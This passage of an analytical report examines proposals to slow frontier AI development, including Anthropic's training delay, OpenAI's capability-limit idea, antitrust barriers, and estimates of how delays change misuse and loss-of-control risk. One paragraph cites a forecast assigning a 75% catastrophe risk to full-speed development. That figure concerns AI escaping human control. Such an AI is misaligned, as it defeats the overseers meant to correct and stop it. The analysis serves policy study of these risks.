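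On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident caused the delay, and that he may extend it. He still calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable." UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* adds that Anthropic will not use a newly trained model to develop stronger ones for its first 14 days, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human ability that would rise as safety methods improve. They did not say what should happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

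By early December the companies do not seem to have agreed with one another on any slower schedule. One obstacle is American antitrust law, which could treat a joint slowdown as a deal between competitors to restrict output, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. The voluntary accord that six companies signed with the Trump administration deals with oversight. On 3 December they set deadlines for it, including the end of the year for an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal controls (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). None of these milestones limits how fast anybody trains or releases a model.

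Even if every rival had also waited and defenders had used every day of the delay, taking six weeks off the ten-year window would have lowered its risk only from 14.0% to 13.9%. Amodei's delay of one or two years would lower it to 12.7% or 11.4%, but only if it bound everyone who could open the window. He says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the Americans waited, a two-year delay would postpone the window's opening by no more than their lead, and its date would then depend on the makers of open-weight models.

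For a delay to help, defenders would also have to make real progress in the extra time. The experts put the yearly risk without the new capability at about 0.3%, so waiting a year adds at most 0.3 percentage points. If the yearly risk during the window is 1.5%, the delay makes up for this by shortening the window by about ten weeks. That is a small reduction, but a year in which nobody patched anything or built a vaccine factory would not achieve it.

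Gan uses a model to make the same point about loss of control. The model takes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A year's pause at the start is assumed to lower this to 40%, and Gan works out from that how much safety research must achieve each month. If the year's research achieved nothing, the pause would raise the risk slightly, to about 76%, because the existing models would remain dangerous during it. Gan warns that nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and nobody appears to have measured this for defences against misuse either.

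The timing of a delay matters as much as its length, because delaying a model's release helps most before the model's abilities have spread. One unconfirmed report, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), says that Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. If that is right, the pause affects the misuse window more directly than the training delay does, because it keeps the newest models from most attackers while selected defenders might still use them.

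It also sets a condition instead of a date. A two-year delay ends after two years whether or not hospitals have fixed their systems. Amodei's proposed law would work more like a condition, since it would block models above certain levels of ability until their safety and security had improved to match. For misuse, the test would also have to cover whether DNA sellers check their orders and how fast ordinary organisations install fixes, because a model can pass all its developer's tests before those defences are in place.
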